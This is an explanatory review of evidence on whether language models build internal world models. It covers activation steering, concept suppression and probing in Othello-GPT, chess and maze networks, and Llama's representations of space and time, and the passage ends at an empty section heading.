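# Do language models hold internal world representations? Evidence from activation steering and concept suppression

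## What it would mean for a language model to have a world model

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the network until its predictions are good. Because nobody writes facts or rules into it by hand, it is unclear what the network has learned. Some researchers think that a network that predicts text about spiders, chess or Paris well enough must have built an internal model of these things, which they call a world model. Others think the network has only stored a huge number of patterns in text. In a survey, Millière (2026) traces this dispute to deep philosophical disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, so experiments alone may never settle it. But experiments have become much more direct, because researchers can now change a single internal quantity while a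 model runs and see how the output changes.

Suppose a language model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and it outputs 8. A researcher then replaces "spider" with "ant" inside the network, without changing the question, and the output becomes 6. The network seems to identify the animal first and then retrieve a fact about it. Yet the same model may fail a question that a child could answer. That failure needs explaining if the model contains a picture of the world, and the change from 8 to 6 needs explaining if it doesn't.

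### From text to activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a model might split "statistical relationship" into "stat", "istical" and "relationship" (Williams, 2025, *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*). Training begins with next-token prediction, in which the model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that could follow. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its computations) to make the token that did follow more probable. Many models go through a further stage in which people compare pairs of answers and the procedure adjusts the weights to favour the kind they prefer.

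The lecture *Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024) outlines how a network computes its prediction. The network assigns a list of numbers to every word, each layer revises these lists, and the final list at the last word yields the prediction. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) examines three Qwen3 models most closely, and each activation in these models has between 2,560 and 5,120 entries. Activations differ for every text, unlike the network's weights, which are fixed after training.

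Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer reads the activation it receives, computes an update, and adds it to that activation rather than replacing it. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that several layers may therefore read and write the same information, so an experimenter who changes it at one layer may not change it permanently.

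An activation with three entries is a point in ordinary space, and one with 4,096 entries is a point in 4,096-dimensional space, where the same algebra applies. A concept direction is a direction in this space that stands for a concept, such as "spider" or "this square is black". A common way to find one is to average the activations from many inputs where the concept applies, then subtract the average for inputs where it does not. This method is crude but works surprisingly well. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) compares it with trained classifiers on a transformer that had learned taxi routes, and reports that the difference of averages identified street intersections more accurately than the classifiers did.

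### Three ways to change an activation

Suppose an activation has only three entries, h = (4, 1, 2), and the direction a = (1, 0, 0) stands for "spider" and b = (0, 1, 0) for "ant". Both directions have length 1, so the strength of a concept in h is the dot product of h with the concept's direction, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Here h·a = 4 and h·b = 1, so the activation is mostly about spiders. The third entry represents something else.

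Steering adds a multiple of a concept direction:

h′ = h + c b

With strength c = 3, this gives (4, 1, 2) + (0, 3, 0) = (4, 4, 2). "Ant" is now as strong as "spider", which is unchanged.

Suppression, which researchers also call ablation, subtracts whatever the activation contains of a concept:

h′ = h − (h·a) a

This gives (4, 1, 2) − (4, 0, 0) = (0, 1, 2). No trace of "spider" remains along a.

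A swap exchanges the two strengths and leaves the rest unchanged:

h′ = h + (h·b − h·a)(a − b)

The first bracket is 1 − 4 = −3 and the second is (1, −1, 0). Their product is (−3, 3, 0), and adding it to (4, 1, 2) gives (1, 4, 2). This operation produced the change from 8 legs to 6.

The directions in the toy example are perpendicular, but a real network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so many directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Let "ant" lie along b = (0.6, 0.8, 0) instead, which also has length 1. Its strength in h is now 2.4 + 0.8 = 3.2. Suppressing "spider" still yields (0, 1, 2), but the strength of "ant" in that activation is only 0.8, so an experimenter who meant to remove only "spider" has also removed three quarters of "ant". The swap formula also stops being exact once the directions overlap.

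To remove a concept, Matsutani and colleagues subtract only the part of an activation that differs from the average. If the typical strength of "spider" were 3, this would turn (4, 1, 2) into (3, 1, 2), a gentler change than setting the entry to zero. They repeat the removal many times because a single pass can leave the same information elsewhere in the activation. They also compare the resulting damage with the damage from removing random directions. Without that comparison, a drop in performance might mean only that any change to the activations harms the network.

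### Why reading is weaker than changing

Researchers have to find a representation before they can change it. They usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to extract some piece of information from a model's activations. Andreas describes a test with texts about beakers of coloured liquid. The texts give instructions, such as pouring one beaker into another and mixing, but never state the result. A linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum of an activation's entries, recovered the state of a beaker in about 75% of cases from models dating from around 2019. Assuming that no beaker ever changes is already right in 63% of cases, so the gap of about 12 percentage points is what needs a better explanation.

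Even a large gap leaves room for doubt, partly because the probe may have computed the information itself. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raises this objection in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* against powerful probes, which are themselves small neural networks. Suppose a model's activations were just a compressed copy of the moves in a board game. A powerful enough probe could learn to replay the moves and output the position of the pieces, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model had computed the board. Linear probes are too weak to do this, so researchers prefer them.

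The information may also have already been in the input. Li and colleagues note that simple counts of which words occur near each other contain a rough linear model of gender and of countries and their capitals. A network can therefore carry over such a model from its input without constructing one itself.

The most important doubt for steering and suppression experiments is that an activation can contain information that a probe detects but the rest of the network doesn't use. In the toy example, suppose all later layers read only the third entry. A probe on the first entry would detect "spider" perfectly, but suppressing "spider" would not affect the model's output.

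Matsutani and colleagues found something close to this in real models. They placed fruit names on the points of a hidden grid and gave the models a random walk over it as a plain list of fruits. A few examples then showed what "two steps to the right" meant on that grid, and the model had to apply the move to a new fruit. Performance improved when the prompt also contained solved examples from other grids, with the fruits in different places. But a probe could recover which fruits were neighbours about equally well with no solved examples and with 32. The models already had a map of the grid without the solved examples, but they used it more with them. Erasing the map, compared with erasing random directions, did more harm when the prompt contained solved examples than when it contained none. Probe scores alone would not have distinguished a model that mostly failed to use its map from one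 that relied on it.

The central notion is therefore causal use. A model uses a representation if changing the representation changes the output in the way we would expect from its content. For example, if a model answers 8 when asked how many legs a spider has, replacing its representation of "spider" with that of "ant" should change the answer to 6. If the answer became 11 or gibberish instead, the experiment would show that the activation matters, but hardly that it represents an animal.

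### What counts as a world model

Quanta Magazine traces the idea of a world model to a 1943 monograph by the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested that the mind builds small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term lacks a precise definition, and Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, collects three definitions from the literature that differ in what they require. One requires simulation of the outside world, another requires causal structure as far as the tasks need it, and the third adds that the model must be efficient to use.

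Mitchell also describes a scale of world models that Andreas proposed, using the solar system as an example. The lowest level is a look-up table, which holds fixed answers to fixed questions. A map of the planets can be used to answer more questions, such as which planet is nearest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving arms, can also show where the planets will be next month. Only a simulator can show what would happen if the Sun were five per cent heavier. Someone who has found a map in a language model may therefore agree with someone who denies that it contains a simulator.

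Li and colleagues offer the most exact definition, and they aim at the level of the map. Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world W is a real living room. A camera turns it into input data X, a network computes an internal state Z from the data, and from Z it computes the output Y, which drives the motors. Now let M be the robot's position on a floor plan. There are two routes from the room to the floor plan. A person can look at the room and mark the position, which is a function φ from W to M. Or the camera and the network can do their part, after which a read-out function g extracts the position from Z. If both routes arrive at the same place, at least to a good approximation, Z contains the world model M:

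φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every state w of the world,

where α is the camera and f₁ is the part of the network that leads from X to Z. Both φ and g have to be simple. If g could be any function, it might do all the work, like the overpowered probe. If φ could be any function, every internal state of every network would count as a model of something.

Several conditions then exclude trivial cases. A world model is learned if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. It is emergent if the output does not already contain it, so a representation of mood would not count in a network whose task is to rate the mood of a review. It is causal if its state determines some aspect of the output. It is local if all this holds only for some range of inputs, and Li and colleagues speculate that local world models may be the best we can hope for in a general-purpose system. Their example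 of a causal world model comes from a network that predicted the next character in Amazon reviews, where one neuron tracked whether the writer was pleased. The network wrote negative text when the experimenters held that neuron at 0 and positive text when they held it at 1.

Perfect performance is neither necessary nor sufficient on this account. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a stored list of move sequences, and Li and colleagues see no point in crediting it with a model of the game. But they acknowledge that the account is undemanding in another way. The mood neuron qualifies even though it is a single number, with no parts that could be coherent with one another.

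Philosophers have instead emphasized structure. Their first condition is structural correspondence, which means that internal states can be paired with things in the world so that relations among the states preserve relations among the things. The standard example is the rat hippocampus, where certain cells fire at certain places and, as Williams describes it, cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected. Shea (2014), in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, argues that such correspondences are too easy to find, and that one can help determine what a representation is about only if the system exploits it. In an example of Shea's that Williams retells, neurons differ slightly in colour, and their shades happen to mirror some relation in a person's surroundings. The shades still represent nothing, because nothing in the brain responds to them.

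Williams divides exploitation, the second condition, into two questions: whether later processing responds to the relations between internal states, and whether the system succeeds at its task because those relations match the world. There is some evidence on the first question. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that adding a particular vector could make a model that was about to output "Poland" output "Warsaw" instead, and that the same vector changed "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". The vector had no effect in 37% of cases.

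The question about success is harder because a language model is trained on text, which has a structure of its own. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone has written about it yet. A model that still output "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland, even though it correctly predicted what people write. Its internal states could mirror the relation between countries and their capitals, or only how often the names appear together. These usually match, but not in cases like Australia, where the capital is Canberra but "Sydney" probably appears more often with the country's name. Williams proposes to use such cases by moving the arrangement of activations closer to the facts, then closer to the word statistics, and comparing how much each change helps the model at the task it was trained for.

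A world model is an internal representation whose parts and relations match those of some domain, and which the language model uses to produce its output. This definition does not require the language model to have a mind. Coelho Mollo and Millière state in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that an internal state can have content even if the system doesn't understand language and isn't conscious.

### The rival view: many rules of thumb

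Neural networks are good at finding shortcuts. Mitchell describes one that was trained to tell malignant from harmless skin lesions in photographs and learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer, because malignant lesions in the training data more often had a ruler next to them. The alternative to the world-model view is that language models also rely on shortcuts, on an immense scale, and contain a great many separate rules that each work for a narrow range of cases, with no shared model of the world from which the rules follow.

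A network trained on the board game Othello provides some direct support for this view. A group of student researchers, whose work Mitchell summarises, found a neuron that seems to implement the rule that if B4 does not appear before A4 in the list of moves, then B4 is empty. Other rules apply to equally small parts of the board. Individual rules can be wrong and can contradict each other, but together they almost always produce the correct board position. Mitchell compares this collection of rules to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions roughly correctly by adding circles to circles.

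The view that a language model relies on many separate rules is a serious alternative to the world-model view because it predicts much of the same evidence. Enough rules would produce the right output wherever the input resembles the training data, and a probe may well find the positions of the pieces because the rules together compute them. A network with the rules "if spider, then 8" and "if ant, then 6" would also give the right number of legs after its internal representation of one animal was swapped for the other. The two views differ in what they predict for unfamiliar cases. Rules for an 8×8 board are of little help on a 10×10 board, whereas an understanding of how pieces flip should still apply.

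Li and colleagues accept that a network can contain a world model that explains only part of its behaviour, with miscellaneous heuristics responsible for the rest. Such mixtures may well be the normal case. Mistakes also don't prove that a model has no map. The taxi network of Beckmann and colleagues contains a highly faithful map of Manhattan but still makes illegal turns, because its representations of different intersections overlap and it sometimes fails to track its position. Beckmann and colleagues conclude that a network can have a map without using it reliably, and they would rather study the various processes of "world modeling" than ask whether a network has a world model.

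### Five claims of rising strength

"The model has a world model" can therefore mean several things, and evidence for a weak version is often mistaken for evidence of a strong one. We separate five claims, each of which adds something to those before it and needs its own evidence.

1. The information is present. A simple probe can read "spider" from the activations, and reads it better than it could from the raw input or from random numbers.

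2. The model uses the information. Suppressing "spider" damages the answer about legs, exchanging it for "ant" produces 6 in particular, and random changes of the same size do neither.

3. The same representation serves many tasks. One exchange of "spider" for "ant" also changes what the model outputs about webs, wings and whether the animal is an insect. If every question needed an exchange in a different place, separate rules would be the better explanation.

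4. The relations between representations match the domain, and the model uses those relations. Cities that are close on the ground have representations that are close in the right sense, for example, and distorting the arrangement distorts the answers about distance in the same way.

5. The whole is coherent. The representations of a domain agree with each other and give consistent answers however the question is put. A model that assigns eight legs to a spider also assigns sixteen to two spiders, and does not call the spider an insect when the wording changes. No single intervention can establish this, because it concerns all the questions that nobody has asked yet. A single wrong answer does count against it, but the error may lie in the representations or in the way the network reads them, and the answer alone does not reveal which.

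## Models trained on board games and mazes

An edit inside a chatbot is hard to judge because nobody can list everything that should change with it. If a researcher replaced "Paris" with "Rome" somewhere in the network, for example, it is unclear whether the output about French cooking should change too. In a board game, the rules determine the position after any list of moves, so an experimenter who changes how a network represents one square can compute exactly which moves should follow. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed training language models on chess for this reason, but examined them only through the moves they predicted. Later studies examined the networks' internals. Most of their models are transformers with roughly 20 to 50 million weights, far fewer than a chatbot has.

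### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same player, and all trapped discs change colour. A move can change discs on the far side of the board, so working out the position from a list of moves takes some computation.

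Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of Othello moves and named it Othello-GPT. Its vocabulary consists of 60 tokens, one for each square that a player can fill. Nothing in the input shows that there is a board, that E6 lies next to E5, or that two players take turns. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games between people.

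After training on random games, the network's most probable next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. For a version trained on championship games, the rate was 5.17%. Memorising games can't explain the low error, because Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opens with C4, which removes a quarter of all possible games, and its error on unseen games was still 0.02%.

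They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, only slightly better than the roughly 27% for a network with random weights. Non-linear probes, which were small neural networks, were wrong on 1.7% of squares for the trained network and about 26% for the random one. This gap shows that the non-linear probe could not work out the board from arbitrary activations. The probe might still have computed part of the board state itself, and its accuracy doesn't show that Othello-GPT uses the board to choose moves.

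### One flipped square

To test for use, Li and colleagues ran the probe backwards. Let x be an activation, p(x) the board that the probe reads from it, and B′ the board the experimenter wants, which differs from the real one in a single square. The loss L measures how far the probe's reading is from B′. The edit changes all 512 numbers in x slightly, in the direction that reduces the loss:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

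Here α is the step size, and the experimenter repeats the step until the probe's output matches the new board. A change at one layer may not last, and in one case the network restored the disc's old colour in the next layer. The experimenter therefore continues the edit through the remaining layers, five in the most successful version.

At the start of an Othello game, White has discs on D4 and E5, and Black has discs on D5 and E4. Suppose the input contains one move, Black's D3. This traps the white disc on D4, which turns black, and leaves White with only E5. A correct response is then one of White's three legal moves: C3, which traps D4; C5, which traps D5; or E3, which traps E4.

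Now the experimenter turns D4 white inside the network, while the input still contains only D3. This changes whether White can legally play at four other squares. C3 becomes illegal because it no longer traps anything, and D2, D6 and F4 become legal because White can now use D4 to trap discs. C5 and E3 remain legal because they depend on E5. No real game contains this position, since Black's first move always captures a disc, leaving White with one.

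Li and colleagues scored each edit by comparing the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's N most probable moves. The error is the number of illegal moves among the network's N plus the number of legal moves missing from them. On 1,000 boards that can occur in play, the average error was 0.12, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Each illegal move takes the place of a legal one and so counts twice, which means an error of 0.12 is about one wrong move in 17 boards.

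On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the error was 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without it. This result is more impressive because a network that had only stored which moves tend to follow which sequences would have no sequence to rely on for these boards.

Kenneth Li's article for a wider audience in The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, explains the logic with a parable. A crow outside a window hears two people call out their Othello moves and starts calling out legal moves of its own. One of the players finds birdseed on the windowsill, arranged like the board. Someone rearranges the seeds, and the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. Finding the seeds corresponds to the probe, and rearranging them corresponds to the edit.

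Li and colleagues used the same edit to find which squares matter for a given move. They flipped the occupied squares one at a time and recorded how far the probability of the move fell. In the model trained on random games, the important squares were almost always the ones that make the move legal, namely those holding the trapped discs and the disc at the far end of the line. Many other squares also mattered in the model trained on championship games, as one would expect if good moves depend on the whole position.

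### Why the first linear probes failed

The board seemed to need a non-linear probe, which was odd. This also made the edits harder to trust, because a powerful optimisation procedure might push activations into strange regions that produce the desired output for unrelated reasons. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) gives a simple explanation. Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players, and it encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white.

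Algebra shows why this prevents a linear probe from detecting colour. Let m be 1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for a disc of the opponent, and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of m and t plus a constant, and the result must be positive for black discs, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and negative for white discs, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The two weighted sums for each colour are opposites, so black discs require a positive constant and white discs a negative one, which no single linear probe can have.

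When Nanda and colleagues labelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of by colour, the accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. They could also flip a disc more simply, by adding a multiple of one direction to the residual stream at each layer. The average error was 0.10, about the same as with the earlier procedure. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and reduced the error from 2.73 to 0.02, even though discs never leave the board in Othello and the training games therefore contain no examples of this.

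Another direction represents discs that the latest move flipped. Subtracting it for one disc should make the network predict moves as if that disc had kept its old colour. The error fell from 1.686 to 0.486, so the network used this information, but the edit was clearly less exact than the edits to the board representation.

### Chess and larger models

Random games are convenient but unlike human text. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, notes that linear edits had worked poorly on the Othello network trained on human games, and suspects that too little data was the cause. He trained two transformers on 16 million human chess games, about 120 times as many as in the larger of the two human Othello collections. The input was ordinary chess notation, one character at a time. The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of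 the time and won 64% of its games against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level. Linear probes correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network.

Karvonen chose a piece that the network was about to move and removed it from the network's internal board, leaving the input unchanged. This edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on the board without the piece from 40.5% to 92.0%.

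This test is less demanding than the one in Othello, because a network that merely stopped moving the piece would also do well, even if it still represented the square as occupied. However, only 85.4% of the moves after the edit were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6% must have been legal only on the edited board, for instance because another piece moved onto the vacated square. The network therefore did treat the square as empty to some extent. However, removing one pawn also made the positions of the other pawns less distinct.

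In human games, unlike random ones, some players are also better than others. A linear probe distinguished weak from strong players with 90.5% accuracy, against 69.3% on an untrained network, although the notation contains no ratings. Karvonen subtracted the average activation in games between weak players from the average in games between strong ones, and added the resulting direction to the network. When games began with 20 random moves, this raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. Perhaps the random moves resembled weak play, and the network continued at that level. From the normal starting position, adding the direction helped little (69.6% to 72.3%), while subtracting it reduced the win rate to 11.9%. The network thus uses an estimate of player skill, which is not part of the board state but helps predict a player's moves.

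In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the Othello work to seven language models, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with about seven billion weights. After training on the full set of random games, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Training on ordinary text first didn't improve the results and often made them worse. On the championship games, GPT-2 had an error rate of 5.6% when trained from scratch and 13.6% when trained on text first.

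When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Yuan and Søgaard interpret this as a sign that the models have trouble looking further ahead. The size of the increase is puzzling, though, because a model that has just added a legal move to the list faces the ordinary one-move task again, so its second move should be almost as reliable as its first.

They also asked whether different models arrive at the same representation. For each of seven pairs of models, they learned a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, and measured how closely the mapped activations matched the real ones. The cosine similarity was between 69% and 97%. They regard this as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes, which seems doubtful because the models compared had learned from only 20,000 games. Bart and Mistral, the most similar pair,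 still made illegal moves about a third of the time on random games, so whatever they shared did not represent the board reliably. The comparison also involved no edits to the activations, so it can't show which representations the models use.

### Mazes

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, studied networks trained to solve mazes, which involve no opponent. The input lists the connections between neighbouring cells in random order, with a semicolon after each, followed by a start and a goal. The network has to output the path. Two networks, nicknamed Stan and Terry, solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. They differ mainly in how they encode a token's position in the input. Stan learned a separate code for each position, while Terry uses a fixed mathematical scheme that handles longer inputs better.

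In both networks, the first layer gathers information about the two cells of each connection at the semicolon that follows them. Together, the activations at the semicolons form something like a map of the maze, with one connection at each. To find how each connection was represented, Spies and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a much larger set. Unlike a probe, it is trained without labels for what to look for. Terry had one feature for each connection. Stan represented each connection with a feature specific to it and a general feature for semicolons, which may explain why earlier attempts to edit such networks with a single probe direction had failed.

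Setting a connection's feature to a high value should make the network act as if that corridor were open, and setting the feature to zero should make it act as if the corridor were closed. Opening corridors worked better than closing them. Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks may rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. Another possibility is that later layers can still recover a suppressed connection from the cell tokens in the input, whereas an added connection only has to be detected once.

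The evidence for this asymmetry is weaker than it first appears, because only Terry gives a fair comparison. Every attempt to close a corridor failed in Stan, but for an unrelated reason. Testing this requires a maze with one extra connection, which the edit then removes. The extra connection makes the input longer than anything in Stan's training data, and Stan fails on such inputs even without an edit.

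Stan failed when an extra connection was given as additional tokens. But when Spies and colleagues kept the input at its normal length and switched on the same connection as a feature, Stan acted on it in 35% of cases. At least part of the network could therefore handle a larger maze than it could take as input. The outputs for long inputs alone would have suggested that Stan had no usable map of such mazes. Although the success rate is low, the result shows that a wrong answer can come from the way information enters a map rather than from the map itself.

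### Many local rules

All these edits change a board or map that the network has already computed, so they don't show how the network computes it. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a post by the student researchers who found the rule about A4 and B4, presents evidence that many such rules together compute the board. As the activation passes through the layers, these rules repeatedly strengthen and weaken the evidence that a square is in a given state. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm, but their best guess is that it relies on a collection of heuristics.

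The edits suggest that these local rules don't undermine the claim that Othello-GPT has a model of the board. The rules compute the board from the moves. When an edit overrides their result, the later layers still produce the right moves for the new board. If each rule went directly from a pattern in the move list to a legal move, changing D4 in one place should not give the right answer at C3, D2, D6 and F4 together.

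The later layers may well consist of local rules too. One neuron seems to respond when three neighbouring squares on a diagonal are, in order, empty, held by the opponent and held by the player to move. That pattern makes the empty square a legal move. The rule takes the state of the board as its input, and a network with enough rules of this kind would be applying the rules of Othello one line of squares at a time.

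One commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argued that a collection of heuristics may be close to the best this architecture can do. A person would update the board after every move, up to 60 times. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer cannot repeat a step in this way, and would need as many layers as there are moves in the longest game. OthelloGPT has eight layers, so it has to work out the effects of many moves in parallel. One general rule also may not take less capacity than separate conditions for each square, because the network would have to store the rule again for each place on the board where it applies.

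Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, offers evidence for both sides. In his most drastic test, he replaced the network's activation with one computed from the board of a different game. A linear probe is a matrix W that turns the activation's 512 numbers into 192, three for each square. Baldwin took the new board b and computed the replacement activation x = W⁺b, where W⁺ is the approximate inverse of W. This potentially destroys everything the network has computed at that point except the board. He tested roughly 28,000 combinations of games, and the edit worked best after layers 4 and 5. In the example he shows, the network still clearly separated legal from illegal moves for the new board. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the board representation is a by-product of rules that determine the network's moves elsewhere.

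But his smaller edits sometimes changed other squares too. When he flipped the disc on A1, the disc on B2 also flipped because the directions for the two squares overlap, and the network then gave too low a probability to B4. Its output was correct for the board it now represented, though not for the board he intended. The directions may overlap in the network itself, or the probe may have picked up a correlation, since A1 and B2 often have the same colour.

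Baldwin also changed the network's representation of whose turn it is. If the network codes the discs as "mine" and "theirs", this should make every disc change sides. After an edit in the first layer, the network rebuilt the board over the following layers, and most but not all of the discs changed sides. In one example, it then gave high probability to two illegal moves. The representations of turn and board are therefore connected in roughly the right way, which is evidence of coherence.

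He had less success with a hidden property of the players, somewhat like skill in chess. He trained a network on games in which each player preferred one corner of the board. A probe identified the corner with 99% accuracy, but a probe on a network trained without such players already reached 93%. Edits could change the network's top-ranked move, but they never fully removed the old preference and also disturbed the network's representation of the board.

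Late in a game, Othello-GPT seems able to predict correct moves without using the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the correct moves sometimes became readable at an earlier layer than the full board did, and this became more common towards the end. A shortcut may be enough at that stage because few empty squares are left and most of them are legal moves. Yet edits to the internal board still worked in 1,000 late positions, with an average error of 0.112. Both a shortcut and an internal board apparently influence the output, so the two views from the previous section can both be partly true of this small network.

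Game-playing networks can do more than apply simple rules. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the network of the chess program Leela represents future optimal moves, and that in certain positions its choice of the current move depends on these representations. However, Leela is a specialised player that receives the board directly, so this finding provides little evidence about what a network can learn from lists of moves alone.

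It is still unknown whether the rules would extend to new cases. A 10×10 board would be the natural test, but Othello-GPT has no tokens for the extra squares.

### From games to ordinary text

These experiments show that next-token prediction can produce more than surface statistics. Othello-GPT was trained only on lists of moves, yet it developed an internal representation of the board. It uses this representation to predict legal moves, and the predictions are correct even for positions that legal play cannot reach. This makes it more plausible that a model trained on ordinary text forms similar representations, but several features of the games made a complete representation more likely.

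The most important difference between Othello and ordinary text is that almost every prediction in Othello depends on the board. According to The Gradient, the board position summarises everything in the list of moves that matters for the next legal move. The Othello network also had no other task, so it could devote most of its capacity to the board. A model trained on ordinary text can predict most words in a news report about Paris without a map of the city, and it has to divide its capacity among a vast number of subjects. It probably represents the parts of the world that often help with prediction, perhaps in detail, and leaves gaps elsewhere.

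The training data also matter. Random games cover a wide range of positions, whereas people play a small and biased selection. When Othello-GPT was trained on championship games, even the best non-linear probe misclassified 9.4% of squares, compared with 1.7% when it was trained on random games. Karvonen's chess results suggest that a large amount of human data can make up for this. It's unclear how far that applies to text, which is far more plentiful than chess notation but also has much more to cover.

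World models are also easier to look for in a board-game model than in a model of ordinary text. The researchers knew what a board looks like before they searched the model for one, and they could check all 64 squares. With ordinary text, according to The Gradient, researchers know at best a small fraction of the world model a language model might contain. They have to begin with quantities whose true values they can look up, such as the coordinates of cities or the dates of events.

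## Space, time and plausibility inside large language models

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from Meta's Llama-2 models. They ran nearly 40,000 place names, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", through a model and saved the activation at the last token of each name. They then trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from these activations. They trained other probes to predict the positions of places in the United States and in New York City, the years historical figures died, and the dates of news headlines and of songs, films and books.

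For the largest model, with 70 billion weights, the probe accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places left out of the probe's training data. The figure was 86% for the United States but only 36% for New York, where most of the places are obscure. For dates, it ranged from 75% for headlines to about 88% for songs, films and books. Non-linear probes were barely more accurate. Adding a question about the location to the prompt made little difference, so the model seems to retrieve a place's position whenever the name appears.

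### Who drew the map?

However, the geography may come from the probe. Suppose Llama-2 has one direction for "in France", another for "in Japan", and no other information about location. The probe is trained on the true coordinates, so it can learn to multiply the first by 46 and the second by 36. It then gives every French town a latitude of 46 degrees and every Japanese town 36, which looks like a rough map even though the model contains only a list of countries.

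Gurnee and Tegmark raised this objection themselves, and tested it by training the probe without any places from one country. A probe that only adds up countries has no number for a country missing from its training data. To measure the error for a town such as Lyon, they calculated the share of places that the probe put closer to Lyon's true position than it put Lyon itself. This averaged 7% when the training data included the country and 16% when it didn't, while random guessing would give 50%. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the rest of the world, but at the wrong coordinates.

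The paper calls this weak evidence that the model has its own spatial representation, because directions for larger regions, such as "in southern Europe", could produce the same result. In New York, leaving out a whole borough raised the error from 26% to 43%, not far from the error expected from guessing.

To test whether the model uses this information, Gurnee and Tegmark changed single neurons in the version with 7 billion weights. They gave it the title and creator of a song, a film and a book, each followed by "was written in 19", and held one date-sensitive neuron at a series of fixed values. This alone changed the predicted decade in all three cases. Setting a location-sensitive neuron to zero most worsened predictions such as "Europe" after "one of the tallest active volcanoes in". We would expect this if the neuron represents longitude, but also if it only represents "in Europe".

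The study establishes the first of the five claims, that the information is present in the model, for both places and dates. It offers a few examples to support the second claim, that the model uses this information. It doesn't establish the fourth, which would require changing Lyon's position on the internal map and checking whether the model's answers about distances and neighbouring towns change accordingly.

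### Left, right and behind

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model sentences describing simple scenes, such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly. This is unsurprising, since the sentence contains the word "above" and the model only has to carry that information forward to the probed token.

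A more informative test is whether the directions for these relations are arranged like directions in space. If they are, "left" should point the opposite way from "right", and adding "above" and "right" should give the direction for "above and to the right". This is only partly true in the full activation. "Left" and "right" are within 15° of being exact opposites, but "in front" and "behind" miss by 84°, where 90° would mean they are unrelated. The sum of "above" and "right" is 67° away from the direction for the combined relation. When Tehenan and colleagues kept only the three dimensions in which the relations differ most, the 84° and 67° errors fell to 6° and 7°. The spatial arrangement therefore occupies a small part of the activation, which would be enough for a spatial model if the rest of the network uses that part.

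To test this, they added one of the directions just before the model answered a question about where an object was. The answer matched the added direction in all 100 trials for "above", "below" and "left", in 79 for "right", in 62 for "in front" and in 5 for "behind". They suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it consists of several tokens, but "behind", which had the fewest matches, is a single word.

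A bigger problem is that a trial counted as a success if the expected word appeared. An edit that made the word "left" more probable, whatever the question, would score 100%. Flipping a disc on the Othello board had consequences for several other squares, and a similar test would be easy here. If the edit really puts the cup to the left of the table, the model should also answer that the table is to the right of the cup. Without such a test, the experiment supports the second claim only weakly, because it shows that the directions affect the output but gives little evidence that they act as positions.

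### Days in a circle

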